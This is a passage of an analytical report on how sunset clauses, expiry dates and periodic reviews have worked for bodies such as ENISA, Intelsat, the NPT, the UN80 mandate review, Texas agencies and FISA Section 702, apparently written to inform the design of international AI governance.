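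Governments and the European Parliament rejected that plan and in 2008 gave ENISA three more years. By 2011 they still had not settled its future, so they extended its existing mandate by another eighteen months. In 2013 they passed a new law that gave the agency seven years and provided for an office in Athens.

The end date led to an open argument, based on an outside evaluation, about whether the agency should exist separately. Such an argument is hard to find in the FATF's public record. The end date also left staff unsure of their future for about five years.

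ENISA became permanent in June 2019, a year before its term was due to end. By then the EU had given it continuing duties under other laws. The 2019 law that made it permanent also added work on EU-wide security certificates for products, which would be awkward for an agency that might close. The Commission must now evaluate ENISA every five years and can propose changing the law if it finds that the agency is no longer justified, but ENISA continues unless legislators act.

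The Internet Governance Forum is an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss how to run the internet. At a summit in Tunis in 2005, governments agreed to create it and asked the Secretary-General to examine within five years whether it should continue. The UN General Assembly extended it by five years in 2010 and by ten in 2015, then made it permanent in December 2025. The forum cannot make binding decisions and has relied on voluntary contributions, so governments had little reason to fight over it. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of how a body with inspectors would fare.

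### The Climate Investment Funds' unused clause

Donor governments set up the Climate Investment Funds in 2008, with the World Bank and regional development banks, to pay for clean energy and climate adaptation in developing countries. UN climate negotiators were still discussing a permanent system of finance, and many developing countries did not want a World Bank scheme to pre-empt it. The funds' founding documents therefore provided for them to close "once a new financial architecture is effective".

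In 2010 negotiators agreed to create the Green Climate Fund, which approved its first projects in 2015. The condition had arguably been met, but the committees that govern the older funds kept them open and started new programmes, including one to help countries move away from coal. In January 2025 a borrowing scheme tied to one of the funds raised $500 million from investors, who will expect repayment whatever happens to the clause.

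There were sensible reasons to continue the funds, since developing countries need far more money than either source provides. But the clause was also easy to leave unused, because it named an event instead of a date and the people running the funds had to decide whether that event had happened. A condition that anyone can check, such as the minimum number of parties in the customs convention that Kouroutakis describes, leaves much less room for argument.

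### The Coal and Steel Community closes on time

Six European countries founded the Coal and Steel Community to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Their treaty took effect on 23 July 1952, and Article 97 limited it to fifty years. The High Authority, which ran the Community, could tax producers, punish cartels and set production quotas in a crisis.

When the European Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired on 23 July 2002, the Community was no longer a separate organisation. Its members had merged its High Authority into the European Commission in 1967, so the same officials could carry on under the EU's general rules on trade and competition. The Commission lost its power to tax coal and steel producers, but it had already cut the rate to zero in 1998. Ministers adopted new rules on coal subsidies on the day the old ones expired.

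The Community left net assets of about €1.6 billion. Governments had agreed to transfer them to the European Community, then the core of the EU, and to spend the income on coal and steel research. But they put this agreement in a protocol to the Treaty of Nice, which Irish voters rejected in June 2001. After a second Irish vote, the treaty took effect in February 2003, half a year after the Community expired. Governments therefore needed a separate decision to let the Commission manage the money on their behalf until then. The resulting Research Fund for Coal and Steel still awards grants.

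Enforcement went less smoothly. In December 2002 the Commission used the treaty that had expired in July to fine a group of Italian steelmakers for running a cartel. An EU court annulled the decision in 2007 because the treaty no longer gave the Commission that power. The EU's highest court later accepted that the Commission could punish old steel cartels under its general competition powers, but the Commission had to start the Italian case again.

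The expiry caused trouble over both money and law enforcement, even though members had fifty years' notice and a successor already in place. The Community closed because its founders had set that date and the members had little reason by 2002 to keep a separate treaty for two industries, not because of how it had performed.

### Intelsat's temporary bargain

Intelsat's founders did not set a closing date. They signed an interim agreement in August 1964 and undertook to replace it.

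The United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It wanted a global network quickly, and wanted it to reach developing countries as well as the profitable routes to Europe. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the network with other countries. European governments wanted access to the technology and a say in the system. They considered threatening to build a rival, but realised they did not yet have the technology.

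The United States and the Europeans settled on interim terms for Intelsat because both expected the American lead to shrink, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States got a fast start and control over the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, and the Europeans got a promise to renegotiate later, when they expected to be stronger. Unlike the states in Koremenos's model, both sides had a fairly good idea of how the balance would change, and they postponed the hardest questions until it had.

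### Who could outvote whom

A committee of the main investors governed the system, and COMSAT managed it. Each investor's votes matched its share of the costs, which negotiators had based on forecasts of telephone traffic. The forecasts counted some long-distance domestic calls, including those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American share.

The annex to the interim agreement, printed in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives COMSAT 61% of the votes. Later members could take no more than 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so COMSAT would always keep at least 83% of its original share, or about 50.6% of the votes. Forethought gives 60.1% and 50.5%. The annex is more likely to be right, because its shares add up to exactly 100% and a starting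 share of 60.1% would have put the minimum just below half.

With a permanent majority, COMSAT could carry or block any ordinary decision. On fourteen important matters, including budgets, large contracts and launches, a decision required votes exceeding those of the largest member by at least 12.5 percentage points. COMSAT therefore needed at least 12.5 points from other members to pass such a decision, but it could block one alone because the others had only 39 points between them.

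The original shares explain the choice of numbers:

| Members | Share of votes in 1964 |
|---|---|
| United States (COMSAT) | 61.0% |
| Western European members together | 30.5% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5% |

The United States could not get the 12.5 points of extra support it needed without at least one European partner, so a united Europe could block a decision. But for decisions needed to get the first satellites into orbit and achieve global coverage, the extra support required fell to 8.5 points after sixty days, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan held together. If those three sided with Washington, Europe could delay the building of the first system but not stop it. As new members joined and the three countries' shares shrank, the United States would have needed another partner as well.

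The committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have mattered, since members who know they would lose a vote have good reason to compromise before it.

### From interim to lasting terms

The interim agreement set out how members would replace it. The committee had to report on lasting arrangements by 1 January 1969, and its report had to represent "all shades of opinion". The United States then had three months to convene a conference. Members were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970. The new terms had to protect existing investments and give every party a chance to help shape general policy.

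Members met the deadlines for the report and the conference but missed the one for an agreement. The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. Delegates failed to agree on a text there or at a second session in early 1970. Japan and Australia then offered a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. A final session began in April 1971, and delegates agreed on the text in May. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* opened for signature on 20 August 1971, exactly seven years after the interim one, and took effect on 12 February 1973.

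| | Interim terms | Lasting terms |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first, and always a majority | At most 40%, however much it used the system |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Assembly with one vote per state | None | Meets every two years, mainly to consider general policy |
| Separate regional satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed, after a set procedure |

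On general policy, the new assembly could mostly just express views and make recommendations, while a board with weighted votes ran the organisation. The larger changes were that the United States lost its majority and COMSAT lost its management role.

### Why the missed deadline did little harm

Article XV kept Intelsat's interim agreement in force until the permanent terms took effect, so its mandate did not lapse when the target date of 1 January 1970 passed. The first satellite had been in service since 1965, and the network had reached global coverage in 1969. Members jointly owned the satellites, and the interim agreement was the legal basis for running them and sharing the costs. If it had expired at the start of 1970, members would have had to agree on an extension or decide what to do with a working network that nobody had authority to manage.

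The drawback was that delay helped the United States. Its negotiators had wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible, and the slow talks gave it three extra years of majority control. According to a note in United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the new terms needed acceptance by two-thirds of the interim members, who also had to hold two-thirds of the investment shares. COMSAT alone held more than half of those shares, so the United States could have kept the interim terms in force even longer by refusing to join.

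A firm expiry date might not have served the Europeans better. An American company operated the satellites and the United States could launch replacements, so the United States may well have had the least to fear from a lapse and therefore the most bargaining power. But a collapse would have embarrassed the American government, which had promoted the network as a Cold War achievement.

The United States had several reasons to give up so much, even though it had a fallback it liked. It had already made the early choices it cared about most, including the use of geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth. It had also promised in 1964 that every party could help shape policy. It needed the other members to stay, since a global network is of little use without ground stations in other countries, and any member could leave the interim agreement at three months' notice.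 Forethought reports that the United States had expected to lose its dominant position in the final terms. The available accounts do not establish how much each reason mattered.

Intelsat's permanent terms remained in force until 2001, when its members privatised the organisation. By then, fibre-optic cables and competing satellites had reduced its business, and the Cold War reasons for American support no longer applied.

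### How often do international organisations end?

Individual histories cannot show how common each outcome is. For that, researchers have compiled lists of organisations and recorded which of them ended.

The largest study of this kind is by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, who traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended, at an average age of 23. Most of the endings took one of four forms, and expiry was not among them:

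| How the organisation ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 |
| Members dissolved it | 58 |
| It became inactive | 48 |
| It merged with or joined another organisation | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also used survival analysis, which estimates how an organisation's features relate to its risk of ending at any given time. Organisations with many members lasted longer, as did those doing technical or scientific work. European regional organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Endings were most common during the world wars and other political upheavals.

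Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, applied the same method to 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. They chose the sample to represent different regions and policy fields and to include the most prominent bodies, such as the UN. Of the 150 organisations, 36 died outright, successors replaced 16, other organisations absorbed 9, and 89 were still active.

They expected flexible founding treaties to help organisations survive, because members could adapt them to new circumstances. They found no such effect for withdrawal rules, loosely worded mandates, or provisions on amendment and expiry. Majority voting was a partial exception, as organisations that used it were more likely to die in their first years but less likely to die later.

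Secretariat size mattered much more. Organisations with more than 50 staff had a 77% to 90% lower risk of death than smaller ones, depending on the statistical model. Only four large organisations in the sample died, among them the League of Nations. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that experienced staff can find compromises, take on new tasks and lobby for their organisation's survival.

The direction of cause is less certain, as the researchers acknowledge, because governments may give more staff to organisations they already want to keep. Exact staff numbers were also available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. Where the literature gave no sign of a sizeable secretariat, the researchers classed the organisation as small. If some of the failed organisations were larger than the surviving records suggest, the figures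 would overstate the effect of staff size.

*The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022), a later study, found a similar pattern. It classes 153 of 534 organisations as major because they had a wide membership, strong legal powers or at least 50 staff. In the original data, 10% of the major organisations had died, compared with 33% of the minor ones.

### What the studies can show about end dates

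It would be easy to conclude from these results that expiry dates rarely kill organisations and make little difference to survival. Neither conclusion follows.

Expiry accounts for only four of the endings Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded, or fewer than 2%. But she did not record how many organisations had an end date, so the share of those that expired is unknown. It would be half if eight organisations had one, and 2% if 200 did. An end date could also have contributed to some of the other endings, because members who know a treaty is about to expire may dissolve or replace the organisation first.

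Her sample also leaves out most of the bodies for which end dates are common, because it covers only organisations that states founded directly, not those created by other organisations. It therefore omits UN peacekeeping missions, ENISA (created by the EU) and the Internet Governance Forum (part of the UN).

Debre and Dijkstra looked for sunset clauses but combined them with amendment procedures in a single yes-or-no variable. A treaty that expires after five years and a permanent treaty that members can amend both count as "yes". If one provision makes survival more likely and the other makes it less likely, the combined estimate could be close to zero.

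Even for the combined variable, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The published coefficient and its standard error imply a 95% confidence interval for the risk of death that runs from about three-quarters lower to more than twice as high. The sample includes only 36 deaths, so the lack of a statistically significant effect does not show that there is no effect.

Recording end dates separately would help, but a simple comparison could still mislead. Koremenos found that states tend to choose limited terms when conditions are uncertain, so if organisations with end dates closed more often, the reason might be that uncertainty rather than the end date. Researchers would need to compare organisations that began in similar conditions, some with an end date and some without.

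Survival is also a crude measure of an end date's effects. ENISA survived every deadline, although the Commission proposed abolishing it as a separate agency. In 1973 Intelsat kept its satellites and most of its purpose, but the United States lost its majority. Intelsat's later ending is hard to classify. Dijkstra and Debre describe it as a death by privatisation, but a footnote in the same paper lists Intelsat among organisations that continued in another form.

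## Does a scheduled review work when the body continues whatever it finds?

The European Commission must evaluate ENISA every five years, but the agency continues unless legislators act on the result. Many treaties and international bodies have a similar arrangement. Such a review cannot close a body by accident, as a failed renewal vote can, but governments also lose little if they postpone it or hold it without agreeing on anything.

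### Late and missing reviews

At San Francisco in 1945, many smaller countries objected to the permanent members' veto, which the great powers would not give up. As a concession, Article 109 of the UN Charter offered the objectors a later chance to reopen the question at a general conference. If no conference had taken place by the General Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, the proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda automatically. A majority of the Assembly's members and any seven of the Security Council's eleven could then approve it, so no permanent member could veto the conference.

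On 21 November 1955, the General Assembly decided by 43 votes to 6, with 9 abstentions, that a conference to review the UN Charter "shall be held at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed in December by nine votes to one, with the Soviet Union against and France abstaining. But the Assembly's resolution also called for "auspicious international circumstances" and left the date to a committee of all the members. The committee reported at intervals until the late 1960s but never recommended a date, and the conference has still not taken place.

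Article 109 of the UN Charter guaranteed a vote on whether to hold a review conference, and members avoided holding one by voting yes without setting a date. They had some reason to hesitate, because all five permanent members would have had to ratify any Charter change it recommended. When members wanted one specific change, a larger Security Council, they used the ordinary amendment procedure, and the change was in force by 1965.

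The first review of the seabed mining system came about eighteen years late. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Article 154 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires the Authority's assembly of member states to carry out a "general and systematic review" of the system every five years. The convention took effect in November 1994, so the first review was due in 1999. Members at first considered a full review premature because the Authority had just begun its work. They ordered one in 2015 and completed it in 2017.

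That review was useful once it happened. A British consultancy, Seascape, did much of the work under a committee of delegates, and the Authority published the findings. Members then asked for the Authority's first strategic plan and encouraged the commission that vets mining applications to open more of its meetings. The second review was due in 2022 and did not begin on time either.

The convention originally provided for a much stronger review as well. Under Article 155, a conference was to reconsider the whole mining system fifteen years after commercial mining began. If the conference had not reached agreement after five years, three-quarters of the parties could eventually have changed the system for everyone, including those that objected. The United States gave this as one of its reasons for refusing to join. A 1994 agreement that rewrote the mining rules cancelled the provision before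 it could apply, but kept the review that could only recommend improvements.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost its end date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The others gave up the right to acquire them, and in return the treaty commits its members to negotiate on disarmament.

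The 1967 American and Soviet drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no end date. Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons permanently before they knew how the bargain would work out, the kind of uncertainty Koremenos's model describes. Negotiators settled on a term of 25 years, which began when the treaty took effect in March 1970. Under Article X, the parties would meet at the end of that term to decide, by a majority of all parties, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

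Ending the treaty was not one of the options, but Article X did not specify whether the treaty would lapse if no option won a majority.

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 1995. The five nuclear-armed members and their allies wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and ten other states proposed rolling periods of 25 years, with a conference at the end of each. The treaty would continue into the next period unless a majority decided otherwise. This would have given members a regular opportunity to end the treaty without the risk of ending it by failing to agree.

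Canada collected more than 100 sponsors for an indefinite extension, already a majority of the 178 parties, so supporters of a limited term knew they would lose a vote. But the nuclear-armed states did not want to win a vote over the objections of a large minority, since the treaty depends on other countries' willingness to keep their promises. On 11 May the parties adopted the indefinite extension without a vote, along with commitments that the non-nuclear states wanted.

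| What non-nuclear states obtained in 1995 | What came of it |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning nuclear tests, to be ready by 1996 | The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, but it has never taken effect |
| Early talks on ending production of nuclear material for weapons | The talks stalled for decades |
| "Systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals | The United States and Russia made large cuts, mostly under treaties between the two of them; the last of these expired in February 2026 |
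| Support for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | A conference planned for 2012 did not take place; UN talks began in 2019 without Israel or the United States |
| A review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings beforehand | The conferences have continued, but most have ended without an agreed document |

The end date gave non-nuclear states bargaining power that they have not had since. The test ban was the only promise with a firm date and the one that governments delivered on time, although negotiations on it had begun more than a year before the conference. The other promises had no deadline or penalty, and by 1995 the non-nuclear states had nothing left to withhold.

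They may not have given up much. A threat to let the treaty end would have been hard to believe, because most non-nuclear states belong to it partly to keep their neighbours from building bombs. Fixed periods would also have carried risks. The first rolling period would have ended in 2020, when the pandemic forced the parties to postpone that year's conference. They met in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A strict expiry date would have come at a very bad time, although under Indonesia's proposal the treaty would have continued by default.

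### Three failed conferences in a row

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally guaranteed only one review conference, in 1975, and let a majority of the parties ask for more. They have held eleven. The conferences of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 adopted a full final document. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty but could not agree on how well it was working. The other six conferences, including the last three, produced no agreed review. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three consecutive failures had never happened before.

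The president of the 2026 conference, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, tried to avoid another failure by circulating a first draft very early. He went through four versions in four weeks, then decided on 22 May not to put the text forward for adoption, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026).

The last obstacle to agreement was a passage on Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. In 2022 Russia blocked agreement over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and in 2015 the United States did so over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of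 weapons of mass destruction.

By custom, the parties adopt a final document only if nobody objects, although their rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote. A state can therefore block a draft that criticises it, as Russia did in 2022. The custom also makes agreement hard to reach even when almost every government is content. If each of 190 governments independently had a 0.5% chance of objecting, the chance that none would object would be about 39% (0.995^190). A vote would avoid this problem, but nuclear-armed states could easily ignore a document they had voted against.

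Even if adopted, the 2026 text would have changed little. It would have reaffirmed what the parties agreed in 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), and it contained no new commitments on disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the five nuclear-armed members, which resisted serious talks about disarmament. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), Kimball, the association's director, finds plenty of rhetorical support for the treaty but little follow-through. A conference can therefore adopt a final document that repeats promises governments have not kept, so the number of final documents is a poor measure of whether the reviews work.

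The treaty has survived these failures. In *No Consensus, Again*, Bandarra (2026) counts sixteen years of deadlock but notes that the NPT is still one of the most widely adhered-to security treaties. Its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons and its inspection requirements did not depend on the conference's success. If continuing the treaty had required the same consensus, any of the last three disputes could have ended it, though governments might have given way with more at stake. Draft AI treaties also include review conferences, and letting those treaties continue regardless of the outcome would likewise prevent accidental lapse but leave governments without pressure to agree.

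### The UN's review of its own mandates

The UN has also tried to review thousands of mandates at once. Its attempts go back to 1954. The most ambitious came after world leaders at a 2005 summit called for a review of all mandates more than five years old. In 2006 the Secretary-General reported that the UN had too many reporting requirements, overlapping mandates, unwieldy arrangements for carrying them out, and too little money for what members had asked it to do. Members then began reviewing the mandates one by one, but gave up in 2008.

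The Secretary-General tried again in 2025 as part of UN80, a reform programme for the United Nations' eightieth anniversary. His report, *UN80 Initiative Mandate Implementation Review*, calls the 2006 method "ultimately unmanageable". This time, staff analysed the texts of resolutions and budget documents in bulk to look for general problems, but did not assess whether any particular mandate was worth keeping.

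Staff found that more than 85 per cent of active mandates lack instructions on review or termination. They also measured how much the General Assembly repeats itself. More than 30 per cent of the subjects of its resolutions in 1990 were still subjects of resolutions in 2024. The Assembly discusses about 215 agenda items every year, and in 2024 about one in five produced no resolution or decision. Staff also compared more than 420 resolutions on recurring subjects from 2010 to 2024 with their previous versions, and over half were more than 80 per cent identical.

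The figures show that bringing a subject back every year does not ensure that anyone examines it afresh. The FATF's ministers similarly reused much of their 1998 text in 2004. But repeated wording does not prove that members neglected the subject. According to the report, small changes of wording can have large practical effects, and repeated debate can build agreement. If a mandate is working well, members may be right to renew it in the same words.

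Some critics think reviewing mandates is a mistake. Eugene Chen argues in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review* (casquebleu blog, 2025) that mandates do not cause the UN's duplication and waste. Most mandates instruct the Secretary-General, who often has broad discretion over which department does the work, so better management could remove much of the overlap without new decisions by members. Chen also says that obsolete mandates generally disappear without a review, because newer resolutions replace them, and that most existing mandates date from the past ten years.

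The last point is weaker than it looks, because a resolution that copies most of its predecessor counts as recent even if members have not reconsidered the subject for decades. But the UN supports Chen's complaint about management, acknowledging in its own report that the Secretary-General has seldom used his authority to propose a list of outputs for members to end.

Chen's explanation of why the earlier review failed is also persuasive. Every mandate has supporters among governments and among the staff whose jobs and budgets depend on it, and none of them want to lose more than their rivals. The review also had no clear link to the budget, so ending a mandate did not free money for anything else. Chen sees no reason to expect a different result while that remains true.

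### What members have agreed since

Some governments wanted firm rules for new mandates. In a *Draft Statement on Mandate Review*, one delegation supported including an expiry or review clause in every new mandate. It also proposed linking reviews to the budget cycle and having the Secretariat routinely recommend mandates for termination.

The resolution of March 2026 adopted the review clauses but made end dates optional. Members committed themselves to reviews that examine "outcomes and impact" as well as activities. They excluded some of the most contentious mandates from the review of existing ones, including those on ongoing political situations with implications for peace and security. According to ISHR's *UN80*, Russia still tried to amend the text and prolong negotiations by a month, and called the vote after both attempts failed. The Secretariat estimated that carrying out the resolution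 would cost $1.1 million in 2026.

The first results have been modest. The Secretary-General had to review all the reports that members require from him and identify those that could be merged or published less often. The Secretariat asked more than twenty UN entities, most of which write such reports, to assess over 600 report series. The entities judged the large majority appropriate as they were. They saw scope to combine the contents of fewer than 5 per cent and to change the frequency or format of about 10 per cent.

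Members discussed these findings on 16 July, and the UN's automatic transcript records some frustration. Japan's delegate observed that the Secretariat had not named the candidates, and the European Union asked for a list. New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, called it "a slow start". The American delegate asked whether a survey of separate entities could detect overlaps between them. A UN official replied that her office had also made an overall assessment, but had largely deferred to the entities because they knew their subjects.

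Members cannot tell from the review whether the reports are as useful as their authors think, because authors assess their own work and the results do not name individual reports.

Rules for reviewing the mandates themselves are still at an early stage. Brattested and Wallace (2026, *GA*), the diplomats leading the work, told the General Assembly on 3 September that model review and retirement clauses had been available since the end of May, and that members could adapt them or write their own. In August they had proposed three main criteria for judging a mandate, also only as guidance: whether it has achieved its objectives, what impact it has had, and how well it fits with related mandates. Each UN body would mainly review its own mandates, and groups of volunteers would test the method first.

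Brattested and Wallace stressed that their proposals put no review mechanism into effect. At the end of September, the Center on International Cooperation wrote in *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* (2026) that members still had to decide whether UN80 would become "implementation or a filing exercise". Members may do better than in 2008 because they now have a searchable register of mandates and a promise of review clauses in new ones, but neither will make them act on what a review finds.

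### What made a review matter

Reviews had the most effect when members had to make a decision that somebody cared about. In 1995 the nuclear-armed states needed an extension of the NPT, and they made promises to get it. At later conferences nobody needed the final document enough to concede much for it. Even a duty to decide is easy to evade if members can agree without setting a date, as they did with the Charter conference.

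An independent reviewer also helps, mainly by finding problems that insiders would rather not mention. Outside experts did this for ENISA, and consultants helped prompt changes at the Seabed Authority, while UN entities that assessed their own reports recommended very little. These cases differ too much for a strict comparison. Outsiders also cannot help much if members see only a summary of their findings, as has usually happened with the Security Council's peacekeeping missions.

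A published reply makes a report harder to ignore. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, has had an Independent Evaluation Office since 2001. In 2011 the office reported that the IMF had failed to warn of the global financial crisis, partly because of "groupthink" among its staff. The IMF published the report together with its management's response. Management must also plan how to carry out the recommendations that the board endorses, so later evaluators can check whether it carried them out. This procedure puts refusals on the record, though it is hard to show how much of any later improvement came from having to reply.

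A review can have some of the force of an expiry date when it comes before a funding decision. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, has no end date, but donors decide every four years how much to give it. Before each funding round, its independent evaluators report on its performance. In the 2002 round, donors asked for a system that would allocate money partly according to how well countries used it, and the facility adopted one in 2005. Its evaluators later found the system too complicated, and the facility replaced it with a simpler one in 2010.

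The drawback is that only states that pay can apply this pressure. Many developing countries disliked the 2005 system, but they had no contributions to withhold. Financial pressure also brings back part of the risk that a review clause is supposed to avoid. Suppose the chemical inspectorate's founding rules cut its budget by a fifth after each independent review until members approved a response. Supporters would have a strong reason to deal with the faults the review found. But the response would need twenty of the thirty votes, so eleven hostile states could block it and keep the inspectorate short of money for as long as they liked.

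## What does experience with sunset clauses in national law show?

The studies of international organisations could not isolate the effect of an end date. National and state legislatures use sunset clauses far more often, and some have counted the results. Texas has carried out more than 600 reviews under its sunset law. At the national level, the US Congress renewed a powerful and intrusive surveillance programme three times, then let it lapse in June 2026.

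### The American state laws

In 1976 Colorado passed the first state sunset law, which set end dates for its regulators and required a review of each regulator before its end date. By 1982, 36 states had some form of sunset law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) reported that a third of the states with such laws had already extended them to more agencies.

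By 1990 about a dozen US states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, by the political scientist Richard Kearney's count. Reviews took up much of legislators' time, and few led to the closure of the body under review. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, later tried committee reviews instead, and repealed those in 2012, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*.

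Texas kept its sunset law and reviews most agencies about every twelve years. Staff examine the agency and publish a report, members of the public comment, and a commission made up mostly of legislators recommends changes. The legislature must then pass a bill to keep the agency. If it does not, the agency may continue for up to a year while it winds down, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). Colorado also gives its regulators a year to wind down.

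The commission gives its totals since 1977 in *Impact of Sunset Reviews*:

| Result in Texas | Number | Per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of agencies and programmes | 603 | 100 |
| Abolished outright | 42 | 7 |
| Abolished, with work transferred or merged | 54 | 9 |

The other 84 per cent of reviews left the agency in place, though often with new rules. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations. In 2025 it continued the department that runs the state's prisons, as expected. It also abolished the Texas Lottery Commission, but the state's licensing department now runs the lottery.

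The Sunset Advisory Commission says its reviews have brought in $1.1 billion in savings and revenue, and returned $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985. In an older document supplied to Oregon legislators, it put its spending between 1982 and 2013 at $37.2 million and the gains at $945.6 million, or about $25 per dollar. These ratios are probably too high. They rest on forecasts made when each bill was before the legislature, and they count the commission's budget but not the time that agencies and legislators spend on reviews. They also don't show whether legislators would have made the changes without the threat of closure.

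The evidence from comparing US states is thin. In 2012 the economists Russell Sobel and John Dove compared regulatory review in all fifty states and found less regulation where rules expire unless officials renew them. But they studied rules rather than agencies, and states with less support for regulation may be more likely to adopt expiry dates, so the dates may not explain the difference.

A legislature has to pass a sunset bill to keep an agency it needs, so people use the bill to pursue other aims. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups use these "must pass" bills to expand government. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill that would have continued five agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. He did so to force a special session on unrelated matters, including which toilets transgender people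 could use. Legislators continued the agencies in that session but did not pass the bill on toilets.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time but does not approve each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. Critics have tried for years to change that.

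The programme grew out of a temporary law. The Protect America Act of August 2007 was due to last 180 days and lapsed in February 2008. Congress replaced it in July 2008 with Section 702, which gave the court a larger role, and has set a new end date at each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

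| Year | New end date | Protections gained | Powers added | House vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | December 2012 | Court approval of the programme's rules; individual orders to target Americans abroad | The programme itself; immunity for companies that had helped with earlier warrantless surveillance | 293–129 |
| 2012 | December 2017 | None | None | 301–118 |
| 2018 | December 2023 | Rules for searches; a court order before the FBI reads results in some criminal cases | A procedure for restarting "abouts" collection | 256–164 |
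| 2024 | April 2026 | Approval by a supervisor or lawyer before FBI searches for Americans; a ban on "abouts" collection | More types of company; drug trafficking; vetting of foreign travellers | 273–147 |

"Abouts" collection means gathering messages that mention a target but are neither sent to nor from that target. The National Security Agency stopped this in 2017. The 2018 law allowed it to start again if it told Congress first, and the 2024 law removed that option.

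The deadline produced little scrutiny in 2012. The Senate voted three days before the section was due to expire and rejected every amendment, partly because supporters said there was no time to send a changed bill back to the House. Many members had little idea how much the National Security Agency was collecting when they renewed the power. Less than six months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents that revealed the scale of the collection.

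By 2018 they knew more, but the main reform was weak. It required a court order only in criminal investigations unrelated to national security, and the FBI reported no such orders in the years that followed.

In 2024 the deadline gave critics more leverage. House leaders cut the proposed term from five years to two to win over Republican opponents, and an amendment requiring warrants failed in a 212-212 tie. The Senate passed the bill shortly after the midnight deadline. Supporters point to 56 changes in the law. But Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, said "I don't think we know" when CyberScoop asked her what good had come of it.

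FBI figures give a partial answer. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. More than half of the fall came before the 2024 law, after the FBI had tightened its own procedures. Congress then wrote the FBI's approval rules into the statute. The FBI had good reason to improve its record before the vote, but it was also under pressure from the court and the Justice Department, so the end date cannot explain all of the fall. Even so, this is better evidence of a change in conduct than anything available on peacekeeping renewals.

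A legal scholar quoted in Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics* argues that end dates on security measures entrench them instead of limiting them. The renewals up to 2024 partly support this, since Congress endorsed the programme again each time and widened it considerably at the last renewal.

### The lapse of June 2026

The 2026 renewal began much like the earlier ones. In April the House voted down an 18-month extension without changes and a five-year extension with some changes. Congress then passed two extensions that were in effect technical rollovers, the first for ten days and the second until 12 June.

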